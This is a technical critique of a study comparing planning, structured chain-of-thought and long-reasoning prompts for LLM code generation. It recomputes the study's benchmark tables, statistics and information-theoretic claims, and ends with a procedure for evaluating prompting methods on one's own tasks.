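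The published table swaps the averages for direct generation and zero-shot chain-of-thought in two rows, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5. For example, it lists 44.65 for Qwen's direct generation, but the six direct scores average 43.59. In the text, the 12.65-point gain for GPT-3.5 from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is based on the correct average, but GPT-5's 13.36-point lead over GPT-3.5 in direct generation is based on the wrong one.

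The swap affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that "step by step" prompting systematically underperforms. With the averages in the right places, the prompt slightly helped the two weakest coders, by 1.1 and 0.7 points, and hurt the other four. Nearly all of its overall deficit comes from the two Qwen3 models, which lost 4.6 and 5.7 points. Across the four non-Qwen3 coders, it made almost no difference (0.2 points). The two Qwen3 models also have identical zero-shot chain-of-thought scores on HumanEval (85.98) and BigCodeBench (14.19), which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

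The supplied plans and reasoning improve on direct generation by an average of 2.8 percentage points for SCoT, 3.9 for self-planning and 4.7 for the long reasoning. The relative gains are 5%, 7% and 9%. Neither set of figures matches the paper's "5–12% on average". SCoT also fell half a point below direct generation on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the long reasoning fell 0.1 points below it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which contradicts the paper's statement that the three methods win consistently.

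Across the 36 combinations of coder and benchmark, long reasoning scored highest in 17 (the paper reports 18), self-planning in 10 and direct generation in 7, with two ties. About three quarters of self-planning's average gain comes from one benchmark, MHPP.

Jin and colleagues report one score for each combination, without significance tests or repeated runs, so the 0.8-point gap between self-planning and the long reasoning is far too small to trust. Ghoshal and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval by direct generation and got 84.1%, while Jin and colleagues got 78.0%. That six-point difference with the same model, problems and method is another reason not to read much into a gap of less than a point between two methods.

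### What the extra tokens bought

Self-planning and SCoT used 200 to 700 tokens per problem, and the long reasoning used 2,000 to 7,000. Jin and colleagues conclude that the two shorter methods achieve 85–95% of the long reasoning's accuracy with about a tenth of the tokens. That range is too low for the averages above, where self-planning reaches 99% of the long reasoning's accuracy and SCoT reaches 97%. Comparing the methods this way is also unhelpful, because direct generation reaches 92% with no reasoning tokens.

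A more useful measure is the number of tokens used per extra problem solved. Over 1,000 problems, a supplied plan solves about 39 more than direct generation and uses 200,000 to 700,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 to 18,000 per extra problem. Replacing the plan with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solves about eight more and uses another 1.8 to 6.3 million tokens, or roughly 220,000 to 780,000 per extra problem. These figures are in tokens rather than money because GPT-5-Mini and DeepSeek-R1 tokens are priced differently.

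The tenfold difference may also be an overestimate. GPT-5-Mini is a reasoning model, so its plans probably used hidden tokens too. Jin and colleagues report an average SCoT length of 380 tokens, which seems to describe the visible text, and do not say whether they counted any hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is visible, so all of it was counted. If GPT-5-Mini had used 1,000 hidden tokens per plan, each plan would have used 1,200 to 1,700 tokens in total, and the long reasoning would have used only about two to four times as many tokens. Jin and colleagues also do not say whether the counts include the exemplars in the prompt.

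Huang and colleagues got a cleaner measure of the tokens that reasoning uses by switching it on and off in one model, Qwen3-32B, and running each problem five times in each mode. On HumanEval Pro, reasoning raised Pass@1 from 71.1% to 76.5% and used a median of 3,318 reasoning tokens. On MBPP Pro, it raised Pass@1 from 68.1% to 69.5% and used a median of 2,221. The HumanEval Pro gain was statistically significant in only two of the five runs and the MBPP Pro gain in none, so a single run can easily mislead.

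One example asks for the two closest numbers in a list. The model reasoned for 7,430 tokens before producing a correct 12-line function of 103 tokens. The reasoning already contained the complete function and continued for another 211 tokens after it.

Models that reasoned at greater length did not reliably give better answers. On HumanEval Pro, four reasoning models scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, although their median trace lengths ranged from 2,410 to 3,318 tokens. On MBPP Pro, two of them scored below Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off.

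Huang and colleagues then cut the stored traces short and had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning off, write the program from what remained. Keeping only the first half produced no statistically significant drop for any model or benchmark. But on HumanEval Pro, the average over the four sources fell from 78.1% to 76.3%, and to 73.7% with only the first quarter. With 164 problems, a real loss of two points would be hard to detect. The test shows that the second half of a trace adds little, but it does not by itself save tokens, because the trace must be finished before half of it can be discarded.

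### Stronger coders gained less

The two models weakest at coding, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, got most of the benefit and accounted for about two thirds of self-planning's average gain. Averaged over the three kinds of supplied help, GPT-3.5 gained 10.5 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 7.4, while none of the other four models gained more than 2.3.

GPT-5's average rose from 59.84% to at most 61.29%. It solved 805 of the 1,353 Python problems by direct generation, 810 with a SCoT, 815 with a plan, 824 with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 792 with its own "step by step" reasoning.

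GPT-5 is also a reasoning model with no setting that turns reasoning off, so it reasoned privately even before its "direct" answers. Jin and colleagues do not report the effort setting, which controls how much it reasoned. They attribute the small gains to large models having internalised reasoning during training, but GPT-5 probably also reasoned while answering, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

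Size alone is a poor guide to the benefit. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained less from plans than Qwen3-Coder-30B, although their direct scores are almost the same.

Jin and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, giving both the same SCoTs on four of the benchmarks. In 174 cases only one of the two succeeded, and in 117 of those it was the larger model. The split between larger and smaller was 46 to 14 for the GPT models and 50 to 23 for the Qwen2.5 models. It was 21 to 20 for Qwen3-Coder, where the 480B version has 16 times as many parameters as the 30B version.

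They read this as evidence that small models cannot extract all the information in a plan, but a larger model usually solves more problems without a plan too. To support the claim, a plan would have to help the larger model more, and on average it helps the smaller model more. Small models do make mistakes even with a sound plan, such as forgetting an import, but that is a separate question.

### Twelve languages

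Jin and colleagues tested other programming languages with HumanEval-XL, an extension of HumanEval. They describe it as 164 problems in each of twelve languages, but every score is a multiple of 1.25, which implies 80 problems per language and 960 in all. They also list C++ and Rust among the languages, but report results for Scala and Perl instead.

The table averages the six coders' Pass@1 in each language, in percent.

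| Language | Direct generation | Self-planning | SCoT | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 67.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 75.8 |
| Go | 60.4 | 57.5 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| Java | 79.0 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| Kotlin | 79.4 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 90.4 |
| Scala | 67.5 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Swift | 59.4 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 73.5 |
| TypeScript | 82.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| JavaScript | 82.5 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
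| Perl | 76.9 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 86.5 |
| PHP | 62.9 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 69.2 |
| Python | 63.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| Ruby | 74.8 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.9 |
| Average | 71.4 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 78.5 |

The top methods rank in the same order as on the Python benchmarks, and their gains over direct generation are somewhat larger, at 5 to 7 points. Zero-shot chain-of-thought, which came last on the Python benchmarks, averaged 71.9% here, half a point above direct generation.

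GPT-5 did worse with every kind of supplied help. It solved 821 of the 960 problems by direct generation, 807 with a SCoT, 802 with a plan and 800 with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Only its own "step by step" reasoning raised its score, to 827. The drops are small but consistent, probably because GPT-5 was following the work of weaker models.

Jin and colleagues argue that plans and templates help more in statically typed languages, the first seven in the table, which check each variable's type before the program runs. The table supports this only weakly. Self-planning gained 6.8 points in the static languages and 5.3 in the dynamic ones, a gap of 1.5 points, though the text reports 2.5. Results vary much more within each group. Among the static languages, self-planning gained 11.7 points in Swift but lost 2.9 in Go, and among the dynamic ones it gained 11.9 in Ruby but only 1.7 in Python.

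Several of the gains quoted for single languages don't match the tables. The text reports that self-planning gains 15.32 points in TypeScript and 6.98 in Go, but the tables show a gain of 7.3 points in TypeScript and a loss in Go. The text also describes self-planning as the best method in five of the seven static languages, but the tables show it leading only in Java.

The benchmark may also have problems. GPT-5 solved 95.7% of the original HumanEval but only 75.0% of the 80 Python problems in HumanEval-XL. Either those problems are unusually hard or some of the tests reject correct programs. Comparisons between methods within one language should be less affected than comparisons between languages.

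### Measuring a plan's worth in information

To explain why reasoning helps, Jin and colleagues borrow a quantity from information theory called conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

X is the task, Y the correct program, and C the plan or reasoning. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice between four has two. The first term is the uncertainty about the program when only the task is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once C is also known. The difference is the information that C adds.

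Suppose the task is to compute the n-th prime Fibonacci number, and there are four equally likely designs, only one of which is correct. Identifying the correct design takes two bits of information. A plan that rules out two of the designs provides one bit, and a plan that identifies the correct one provides two. A plan that only restates the task provides none, however long it is.

Jin and colleagues add an upper limit, in which L is the length of the reasoning in tokens and V the size of the model's vocabulary:

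$$I(Y; C \mid X) \le L \log_2 V$$

The limit is correct but too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits, so a 380-token SCoT could hold about 5,700 bits. The limit can't explain why a short plan does nearly as well as a long trace, because both carry far less information than it allows.

The paper calls its analysis conceptual and does not measure any of these quantities. It instead treats a higher Pass@1 score as a sign that the plan held more information, or more information per token if the plan was short. The theory therefore cannot be tested separately from the scores. The paper also uses it to explain opposite results. Plans are supposed to help most on hard tasks in the Python benchmarks because the uncertainty is high, but in the language comparison they are supposed to help most in static languages because the uncertainty is low.

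There is also a gap in the mathematics. Jin and colleagues explain harmful reasoning by saying that it raises H(Y | X, C), the uncertainty that remains. A single bad plan can do that, but on average extra knowledge never increases entropy, so mutual information is never negative. What can go wrong is the coder's use of the plan. If Q is the probability that the coder gives to the correct program, then its average error is:

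$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X, C)] = H(Y \mid X, C) + D$$

D is zero for an ideal reader of the plan and positive for any other. The paper's account assumes an ideal reader, which effectively omits D.

Models do not always use the text before their code as an ideal reader would. *Are They All Good?* (2025) found that 18.5% of programs written after correct reasoning were wrong, and that 11.9% of correct programs came with flawed reasoning. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed comments written for a different problem at the start of a model's answer. An ideal reader would have ignored them, but pass@1 fell by 20.8 points on average, compared with 17.9 points for random text of the same length.

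Researchers can measure uncertainty directly. Wen and colleagues came close to this for CodePlan by calculating how hard a plan and an answer were to predict, though not for programs. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model's uncertainty as it reasons about altered task descriptions, and found that chain-of-thought did not always help. Neither study ranks the five methods.

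### Later comparisons

Later work mostly confirms that a weak coder benefits from a stronger model's text, but it does not confirm that self-planning beats direct generation when the coder has to write the plan itself.

Wang and colleagues compared direct generation with generation from a model's own plan, using 13 models on LiveCodeBench and Code2Bench with built-in reasoning switched off where possible. The plan helped in nine of the 26 comparisons and hurt in 17, with an average loss of 1.4 points. The largest loss was 8.6 points, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the few models that gained on both benchmarks, by 1.2 and 4.3 points, and its plans also raised the score of every other coder in the study. On Hadhoud and colleagues' contest problems, models likewise did no better with their own explanation of a solution than with none.

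Pan and colleagues came closest to running the condition missing from the 2025 comparison, because they kept the format of the plan fixed and changed only which model wrote it. Qwen3-8B solved 39.2% of LiveCodeBench when it began its answer with its own block of comments outlining the solution. It scored 12.6 to 19.7 points higher when each of three stronger models wrote the block instead. Across four weak coding models, blocks from stronger models raised Pass@1 by about 14 points on average.

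They also tried self-planning prompts, in one call and in two, on GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which are stronger than those four coders. The four changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was statistically significant.

SCoT's place just behind self-planning is less settled, since the two methods came out even in Pan and Zhang's tests.

Free-form reasoning has the most consistent support, though its margin varies with the task. Huang and colleagues measured gains of 5.4 points on HumanEval Pro and 1.4 on MBPP Pro in a single model, while DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved other coders' scores by 4.7 points on average. Huang and colleagues also tested bug fixing on BugsInPy, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Reasoning more than doubled the share of bugs fixed, but only from 3.5% to 7.9%, and the gain was significant in four of the five runs.

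## Checking that a result holds across datasets and kinds of task

An average over six benchmarks is a good guide only if the result holds for the reader's own kind of task. Jin and colleagues report that self-planning scores slightly higher than SCoT on average but varies more from dataset to dataset, with a standard deviation of 4.2% against 3.1% for SCoT. They conclude that SCoT's template gives steadier results on standardised benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP, while self-planning adapts better to open-ended tasks such as those in BigCodeBench, but their table of scores supports only a small part of this.

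### Four things that could vary

The standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its mean. It is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. Jin and colleagues don't say which numbers they used, and there are at least four candidates.

The simplest measure of how much a method's results vary is the spread of its raw scores across datasets. That spread mostly reflects how hard the benchmarks are, because any method will do better on HumanEval than on BigCodeBench. The spread of its gains over direct generation is more useful because it removes most of the difference in difficulty. The spread across coder models would show whether a method works equally well for weak and strong ones. Readers can't calculate the spread across repeated runs of the same experiment from Jin and colleagues' paper, because it reports no repeated runs.

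The first three can all be worked out from the scores in their table. Averaging over the six coders gives these Pass@1 figures, in percent:

| Benchmark | Direct generation | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Self-planning | SCoT | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 26.1 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 22.5 | 30.9 |
| CodeHarmony | 67.3 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.3 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
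| MBPP | 56.6 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| MHPP | 39.0 | 40.1 | 56.9 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| OpenEval | 47.6 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 48.8 |

### Recomputing the spread

Self-planning's six average raw scores have a mean of 57.7 and a population standard deviation of 19.4. The standard deviation for SCoT is 20.7, so by this measure SCoT varies slightly more than self-planning. Direct generation's is 19.5, which confirms that the spread comes mainly from the benchmarks.

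A method's gain is its score minus the direct-generation score in the same row. In table order, self-planning's gains are +0.8, −1.8, +5.7, −1.2, +17.9 and +2.0 points, with a mean of 3.9. Their distances from the mean are −3.1, −5.7, 1.8, −5.1, 14.0 and −1.9. The squares of these distances average 45.5, and the square root of that average, the standard deviation, is 6.7 points. SCoT's gains are −3.6, −2.1, +6.0, −0.8, +16.2 and +0.9 points, with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 6.7.

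| Reading of "variance" (standard deviation, in points) | Self-planning | SCoT | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 4.2 | 3.1 | not given |
| Raw scores across benchmarks | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| Gains across benchmarks | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Gains across benchmarks, without MHPP | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Average scores across coders | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Average gains across coders | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

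None of these readings gives 4.2 and 3.1. Dividing by five instead of six when averaging the squares, as is common for small samples, raises every figure computed from all six benchmarks or coders by about a tenth, but still does not give the published pair. The closest match is the spread of average scores across coders, at 4.1 and 3.5. If the published numbers came from there, they measure variation across coders, not datasets.

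How the methods rank on consistency depends on how it is measured. Self-planning varies more than SCoT in only one of the five recomputed rows. The two vary equally in their gains across benchmarks, which is the measure closest to what a user would want to know. DeepSeek-R1's long free-form reasoning varies less than either, but that changes when MHPP is left out.

### One benchmark supplies most of the gain

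MHPP accounts for about three quarters of self-planning's total gain and 72% of the variance in its gains. For SCoT, MHPP provides 97% of the total gain. On the other five benchmarks, the average gain is 1.1 points for self-planning, 0.1 for SCoT and 2.7 for long reasoning. Most of these gains come from HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 alone gained over 20 points with each method.

MHPP has a standardised format, but it is much harder than HumanEval, and its problem descriptions contain distracting details that a plan can leave out. The results therefore fit a difference in difficulty better than a difference between standardised and open-ended tasks. Jin and colleagues also say that gains grow with difficulty, but they overstate the effect. They describe gains of 15–30% on MHPP for all models with the two structured methods. With self-planning, however, only the two weakest of the six coders gained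 more than 15 points, and the other four gained between 11.0 and 13.8.

The starting scores may also be unreliable. Jin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 8.57% of MHPP by direct generation, which is 18 of 210 problems. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and measured 26.2% at a temperature of 0.5 and 21.0% at 1.0. Starting from 26.2%, the gain from a plan would fall from 28.6 points to 10.9, in line with the gains for the larger Qwen models, and self-planning's average gain on MHPP would fall from 17.9 points to 15.0. This correction is rough, since whatever lowered the direct score may have lowered the planned score too.

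Liu and colleagues also report the score of the model that wrote the plans, which Jin and colleagues left out. GPT-5-Mini solved 55.2% of MHPP by direct generation. The six coders averaged 56.9% with its plans and 39.0% without them. A large part of the gain on MHPP may simply come from weaker models using plans written by a model that is strong on that benchmark.

### Does the template suit standardised tasks?

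On HumanEval, SCoT beat self-planning by 0.3 points, which is 3 programs out of 984 across the six coders. On MBPP it led by 0.4 points, or 13 programs out of 3,000.

Running the same experiment twice can produce differences this small. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, ran one chain-of-thought experiment on two machines, using the same eight small models and the same 150 MBPP problems with added tests. The average Pass@1 was 58.66% on one machine and 58.25% on the other, a difference of 0.4 points, or five programs in 1,200.

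On HumanEval, the six coders' scores varied less with SCoT than with self-planning (standard deviations of 3.6 and 5.0 points), mainly because the weakest coder did better with SCoT (86.0% against 82.3%). On MBPP the standard deviations were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.1. The HumanEval result might give a developer with a small model a weak reason to prefer SCoT, since it depends mainly on one coder solving six more of the 164 problems.

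Both methods scored lower than direct generation on MBPP, so the choice between them matters less than whether to use a plan at all.

### Does a plan suit open-ended tasks?

The BigCodeBench scores look more favourable to the claim, but they appear to cover only 148 tasks. BigCodeBench labels 148 of its tasks "hard", and these often combine several function calls or subject areas. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) and *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) both used this subset. The open-ended tasks that Jin and colleagues used are therefore probably harder than BigCodeBench as a whole, for which *A Theoretical Analysis* gives an average of 2.8 libraries per task.

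The table converts their percentages into problems solved out of 148.

| Coder | Direct generation | Self-planning | SCoT | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27 | 30 | 25 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 34 | 34 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 44 | 43 | 34 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 47 | 43 | 33 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 43 | 44 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 47 | 45 | 38 | 51 |
| Total out of 888 | 232 | 239 | 200 | 274 |

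Self-planning solved more problems than SCoT for five coders and the same number for GPT-3.5. But it beat direct generation by only 7 programs out of 888, since GPT-3.5 gained 10 and the other five coders together lost 3. SCoT did worse than direct generation for every coder except GPT-3.5. On these tasks, the template generally hurt results and the plan had little overall effect.

Long reasoning scored highest, but its gains were uneven too. The two weakest coding models account for 35 of the 42 extra programs, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained nothing and Qwen3-Coder-30B lost two. Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains as consistent, at 8–13% across models.

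Zero-shot chain-of-thought averaged only 20.8% because of the doubtful scores of the two Qwen3 models. The other four models averaged 24.2% with it and 23.3% without it.

### How much 148 problems can show

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that a method might meet, and a different sample would give a different score. The standard error estimates how much. For a pass rate p on n problems it is:

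$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A pass rate of 27% on 148 problems has a standard error of 3.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it would run from roughly 20% to 34%.

Comparing two methods on the same problems is more precise, because a problem that both solve or both fail tells nothing about the difference between them. Only the disagreements count. Let b be the number of problems that only the first method solves and c the number that only the second solves. The difference in pass rate is (b − c)/n, and if the methods are equally good its standard error is about:

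$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 43 problems with a plan and 33 with a template. Jin and colleagues don't publish results for individual problems, so we don't know how many were solved by only one of the two prompts. The published percentages would be the same whether 10 problems were solved only with the plan and none only with the template, or 20 only with the plan and 10 only with the template. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the first would happen by chance in about two in a thousand experiments, and one at least as uneven as the second in about one in ten.

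Agreement among the six coders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all tried the same 148 problems and apparently received the same plan and template for each one. A mistake in a template could mislead every coder. If each coder's two methods disagreed on 22 problems (15%), the standard error for one coder would be 3.2 points. The standard error for the average of six would be between 1.3 points, if the coders' results were independent, and 3.2, if they all rose and fell together. SCoT's average deficit of 4.4 points would then be between 1.4 and 3.4 standard errors, which ranges from unremarkable to convincing.

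The deficit is probably real, because it appears for five coders and reaches ten problems for one of them. It is unclear how far it extends beyond these 148 tasks.

### Why a control-flow template might not suit libraries

Most of the work of writing a short algorithm, such as one that finds the largest inner sum, is getting the sequences, branches and loops right, but when a program uses libraries, the loops are often inside the library.

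Suppose a task asks for a function that reads a table of sales, adds up the sales for each month and returns a bar chart. With pandas, a Python library for working with tables, the main step is one line:

```python
chart = table.groupby("month")["sales"].sum().plot.bar()
```

A template would tend to set up a total for each month, loop through the rows, add each sale to the right total, then loop through the months and draw a bar for each. This logic is correct, but it encourages the coder to write by hand what pandas already does, which could introduce errors with missing values or the order of the months. It also leaves out details that the tests are likely to check, such as the exact type of object to return. A plan step such as "Group the sales by month and add them up" leaves the coder free to pick the library call.

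This explanation fits the BigCodeBench scores but fits other evidence less well. SCoT's input-output line could name the type of the returned object, which ought to help with libraries. When Pan and Zhang had models write whole working projects, SCoT scored slightly above self-planning with both models they tested. If the three exemplars in Jin and colleagues' SCoT prompt showed short algorithms, GPT-5-Mini may have written templates in that style for tasks that needed something else, and different exemplars might remove the deficit.

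Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. They had each model write pseudocode before its program and compared this with direct generation on both MHPP and 298 BigCodeBench tasks. Like SCoT, pseudocode spells out control flow. If control flow were the wrong thing to spell out for library tasks, the pseudocode should have helped more on MHPP than on BigCodeBench.

The effect of pseudocode varied by model and dataset. With pseudocode, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B fell from 25.2% to 21.4% on MHPP but rose from 7.4% to 10.4% on BigCodeBench, both at a temperature of 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that pseudocode helps this model interpret instructions with several steps. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose slightly from 26.2% to 27.6% on MHPP and showed a similar pattern on BigCodeBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano fell from 21.9% to 17.6% on MHPP and from 8.1% to 6.7% on BigCodeBench, and its GPT-5-Mini fell from 55.2%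 to 49.0% on MHPP.

A statistical test over all paired results found no significant difference between pseudocode and direct generation (p = 0.705, well above the 0.05 threshold for significance). Liu and colleagues still reject the hypothesis that the two are the same, because the effects differ so much between models. The test doesn't justify that conclusion, though their scores clearly show the variation between models.

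Some of that variation comes from set-up details unrelated to planning. Pseudocode lowered CodeLlama 13B's score on MHPP by 9.0 points at a temperature of 0.5, but by 0.5 points at a temperature of 1.0. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score in direct generation rose from 26.2% to 32.4% when the prompt included a warning that the description might contain noise and an instruction to infer the intended behaviour, although the descriptions contained no noise. With that warning, pseudocode scored 1.4 points below direct generation instead of 1.4 points above it.

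### Evidence from small models and circuit design

The effect of a prompt seems to carry over fairly well between closely related benchmarks. Al Mamun and Uddin compared five prompting methods with direct generation on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with added tests. Each method changed the score in the same direction on both benchmarks. Least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits the problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, much as it would with a plan, scored below direct generation on both (61.5% against 67.7%, and 54.3% against 56.0%) and used almost six times as many tokens. Chain-of-thought prompting scored above direct generation on both, by 1.5 and 2.7 points. But both benchmarks consist of short Python functions, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

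Hardware design is much further from ordinary programming. Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits, where many parts operate at the same time and a small timing mistake can ruin the design. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two Verilog benchmarks, generating 20 programs per task in each condition. VerilogEval v2 has 156 tasks and simulates each design on a limited set of inputs. VeriThoughts uses formal methods to check that each design behaves the same as a reference design for every input.

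They compared the plain prompt with a structured one, which sorts the task and the answer into labelled fields. The structured prompt is looser than SCoT because it fixes the format of the answer but not the control flow. They also tried adding a reasoning step, and having the model rewrite the specification before designing the circuit. The table gives Pass@1 in percent for five of the models, prompted without exemplars.

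| Model and benchmark | Plain prompt | Structured | Structured with reasoning | Rewritten specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, VeriThoughts | 90.2 | 93.6 | 91.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, VerilogEval v2 | 67.2 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, VeriThoughts | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, VerilogEval v2 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 71.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, VeriThoughts | 42.8 | 66.1 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
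| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, VerilogEval v2 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, VeriThoughts | 67.3 | 24.9 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, VerilogEval v2 | 42.8 | 13.8 | 42.7 | 20.5 |
| VeriThoughts-7B, VeriThoughts | 76.4 | 43.3 | 23.8 | 32.4 |
| VeriThoughts-7B, VerilogEval v2 | 42.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

The structured prompt raised Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's score by 23.3 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.8 on the other. Rewriting the specification lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by over 10 points on VeriThoughts and raised it by 1.6 on VerilogEval v2. The structured prompt with reasoning beat the plain prompt for eight of the 11 open models on VeriThoughts but for only three on VerilogEval v2.

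The models themselves rank in much the same order on both benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.868 between the two sets of scores. A benchmark can therefore be useful for identifying the stronger model but unreliable for choosing a prompt.

Whether additions to a prompt help can depend on how the model was trained. VeriThoughts-7B, which was trained specifically to write Verilog, performed much worse with every addition to the plain prompt on both benchmarks. Collini and colleagues think it had learned to answer in one rigid format and could no longer follow other instructions well.

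Adding three worked examples to the plain prompt reduced the general-purpose Qwen2.5 3B's score on VeriThoughts from 62.9% to 7.0%. With the same examples in the structured prompt, the model scored 51.4%, so the structured format appears to have prevented most of the drop.

### Changing the wording of the task

A method that outperforms others on a benchmark's exact wording may do worse than them on typical requests, which contain typing errors and loose phrasing. Liu and colleagues changed the task descriptions in seven ways, including random capital letters, swapped letters, synonyms, changed word endings, and translation into another language and back. They averaged the absolute changes in score relative to the original descriptions, so a rewording that raised the score counted as much as one that lowered it by the same amount.

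Neither approach was clearly more robust, but they were sensitive to different edits. Over the seven kinds of edit, scores changed by an average of 12.7% for direct generation and 13.4% with pseudocode first (reading one misprinted entry, 8028, as 8.028, which fits its rank). Replacing words with synonyms changed direct generation's scores by 16.3% and the pseudocode scores by 8.0%. Changing word endings affected the pseudocode scores more, by 22.1% compared with 10.1% for direct generation.

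One example is a scheduling task that gives each job a start time and a duration, and asks for the order in which to run them. From the original description, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote pseudocode that sorts all jobs by duration. When some letters in the description had the wrong case, it switched to pseudocode that keeps track of the current time and chooses among the jobs that have already arrived. The first approach fails because it ignores the start times. The second is a better idea, but the program, as printed, never removes a finished job from its list, so it would run forever.

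Unlike typing errors, which leave a task's meaning intact, ambiguity changes what counts as a correct answer. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 tasks from HumanEval and BigCodeBench. In one task, the original function multiplies the odd digits of a number, but the ambiguous version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the tests still expect 15 (3 × 5), so a program that multiplies all four digits and returns 180 fails.

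Each of six models generated five programs for every version, and these were run on the original tests. Ambiguity lowered Pass@1 by an average of 7.2 points. More than half of that loss comes from GPT-4 on BigCodeBench and HumanEval together. The BigCodeBench part looks odd because GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points there with every kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10. A loss that hardly depends on the kind of ambiguity suggests a fault in the set-up, such as answers in a format that the tests could not run. Without GPT-4, the average loss is 4.2 points.

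The study doesn't compare planning methods, but it includes one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.8 points on average, the least of the six models. On the 164 BigCodeBench tasks whose wording the researchers had checked by hand, it lost 4.2 points, more than three of the other models did. Long reasoning may help a model guess the intended meaning of a short function, but there is little sign that it does so for library tasks.

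Ambiguity also made the models less consistent. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that the same model wrote for the same description, and calculated how often the two differed on at least one test. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, this rate rose from 14.1% with the original descriptions to 28.3% with the ambiguous ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it rose from 5.7% to 22.1%.

Consistent answers from a model don't show that the task description is clear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines the case in which a model interprets a vague task the same way every time, even if that reading is wrong.

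### Testing a method on one's own tasks

Results depend heavily on the model, the benchmark and the prompt, so a small experiment on one's own tasks is often more useful than a published average. The following procedure avoids most of the problems described above.

1. Collect tasks from the work the method is meant for, each with tests that a correct program should pass. Sort them into kinds before running anything, for example self-contained functions and tasks that use libraries. If they are all hard or all easy, the results will apply only to that level of difficulty.

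2. Run every method on the same tasks with the same coder, temperature and way of extracting the code. Give direct generation as many exemplars as the planning prompt has. If another model writes the plan, also record how that model does on its own.

3. Repeat each combination at least five times, since a single run can easily mislead, and have the planner write a new plan every time so that one bad plan doesn't spoil every run.

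4. Read some of the failures before calculating anything. GPT-5-Mini's Pass@1 on VeriThoughts fell from 92.5% to 51.4% when it rewrote the specification first. Collini and colleagues found that it was adding a test program that nobody had asked for, which made the evaluation fail. Once they removed the extra code, its score was in line with their other results.

5. Calculate the gain for each task, and average the gains separately for each kind of task.

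6. Put a confidence interval around every average.

For the last two steps, let d_i be the share of runs that pass on task i with the method, minus the share that pass without it. If the mean of these differences is d̄, their standard deviation is s and there are n tasks, the 95% interval is approximately:

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96 \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

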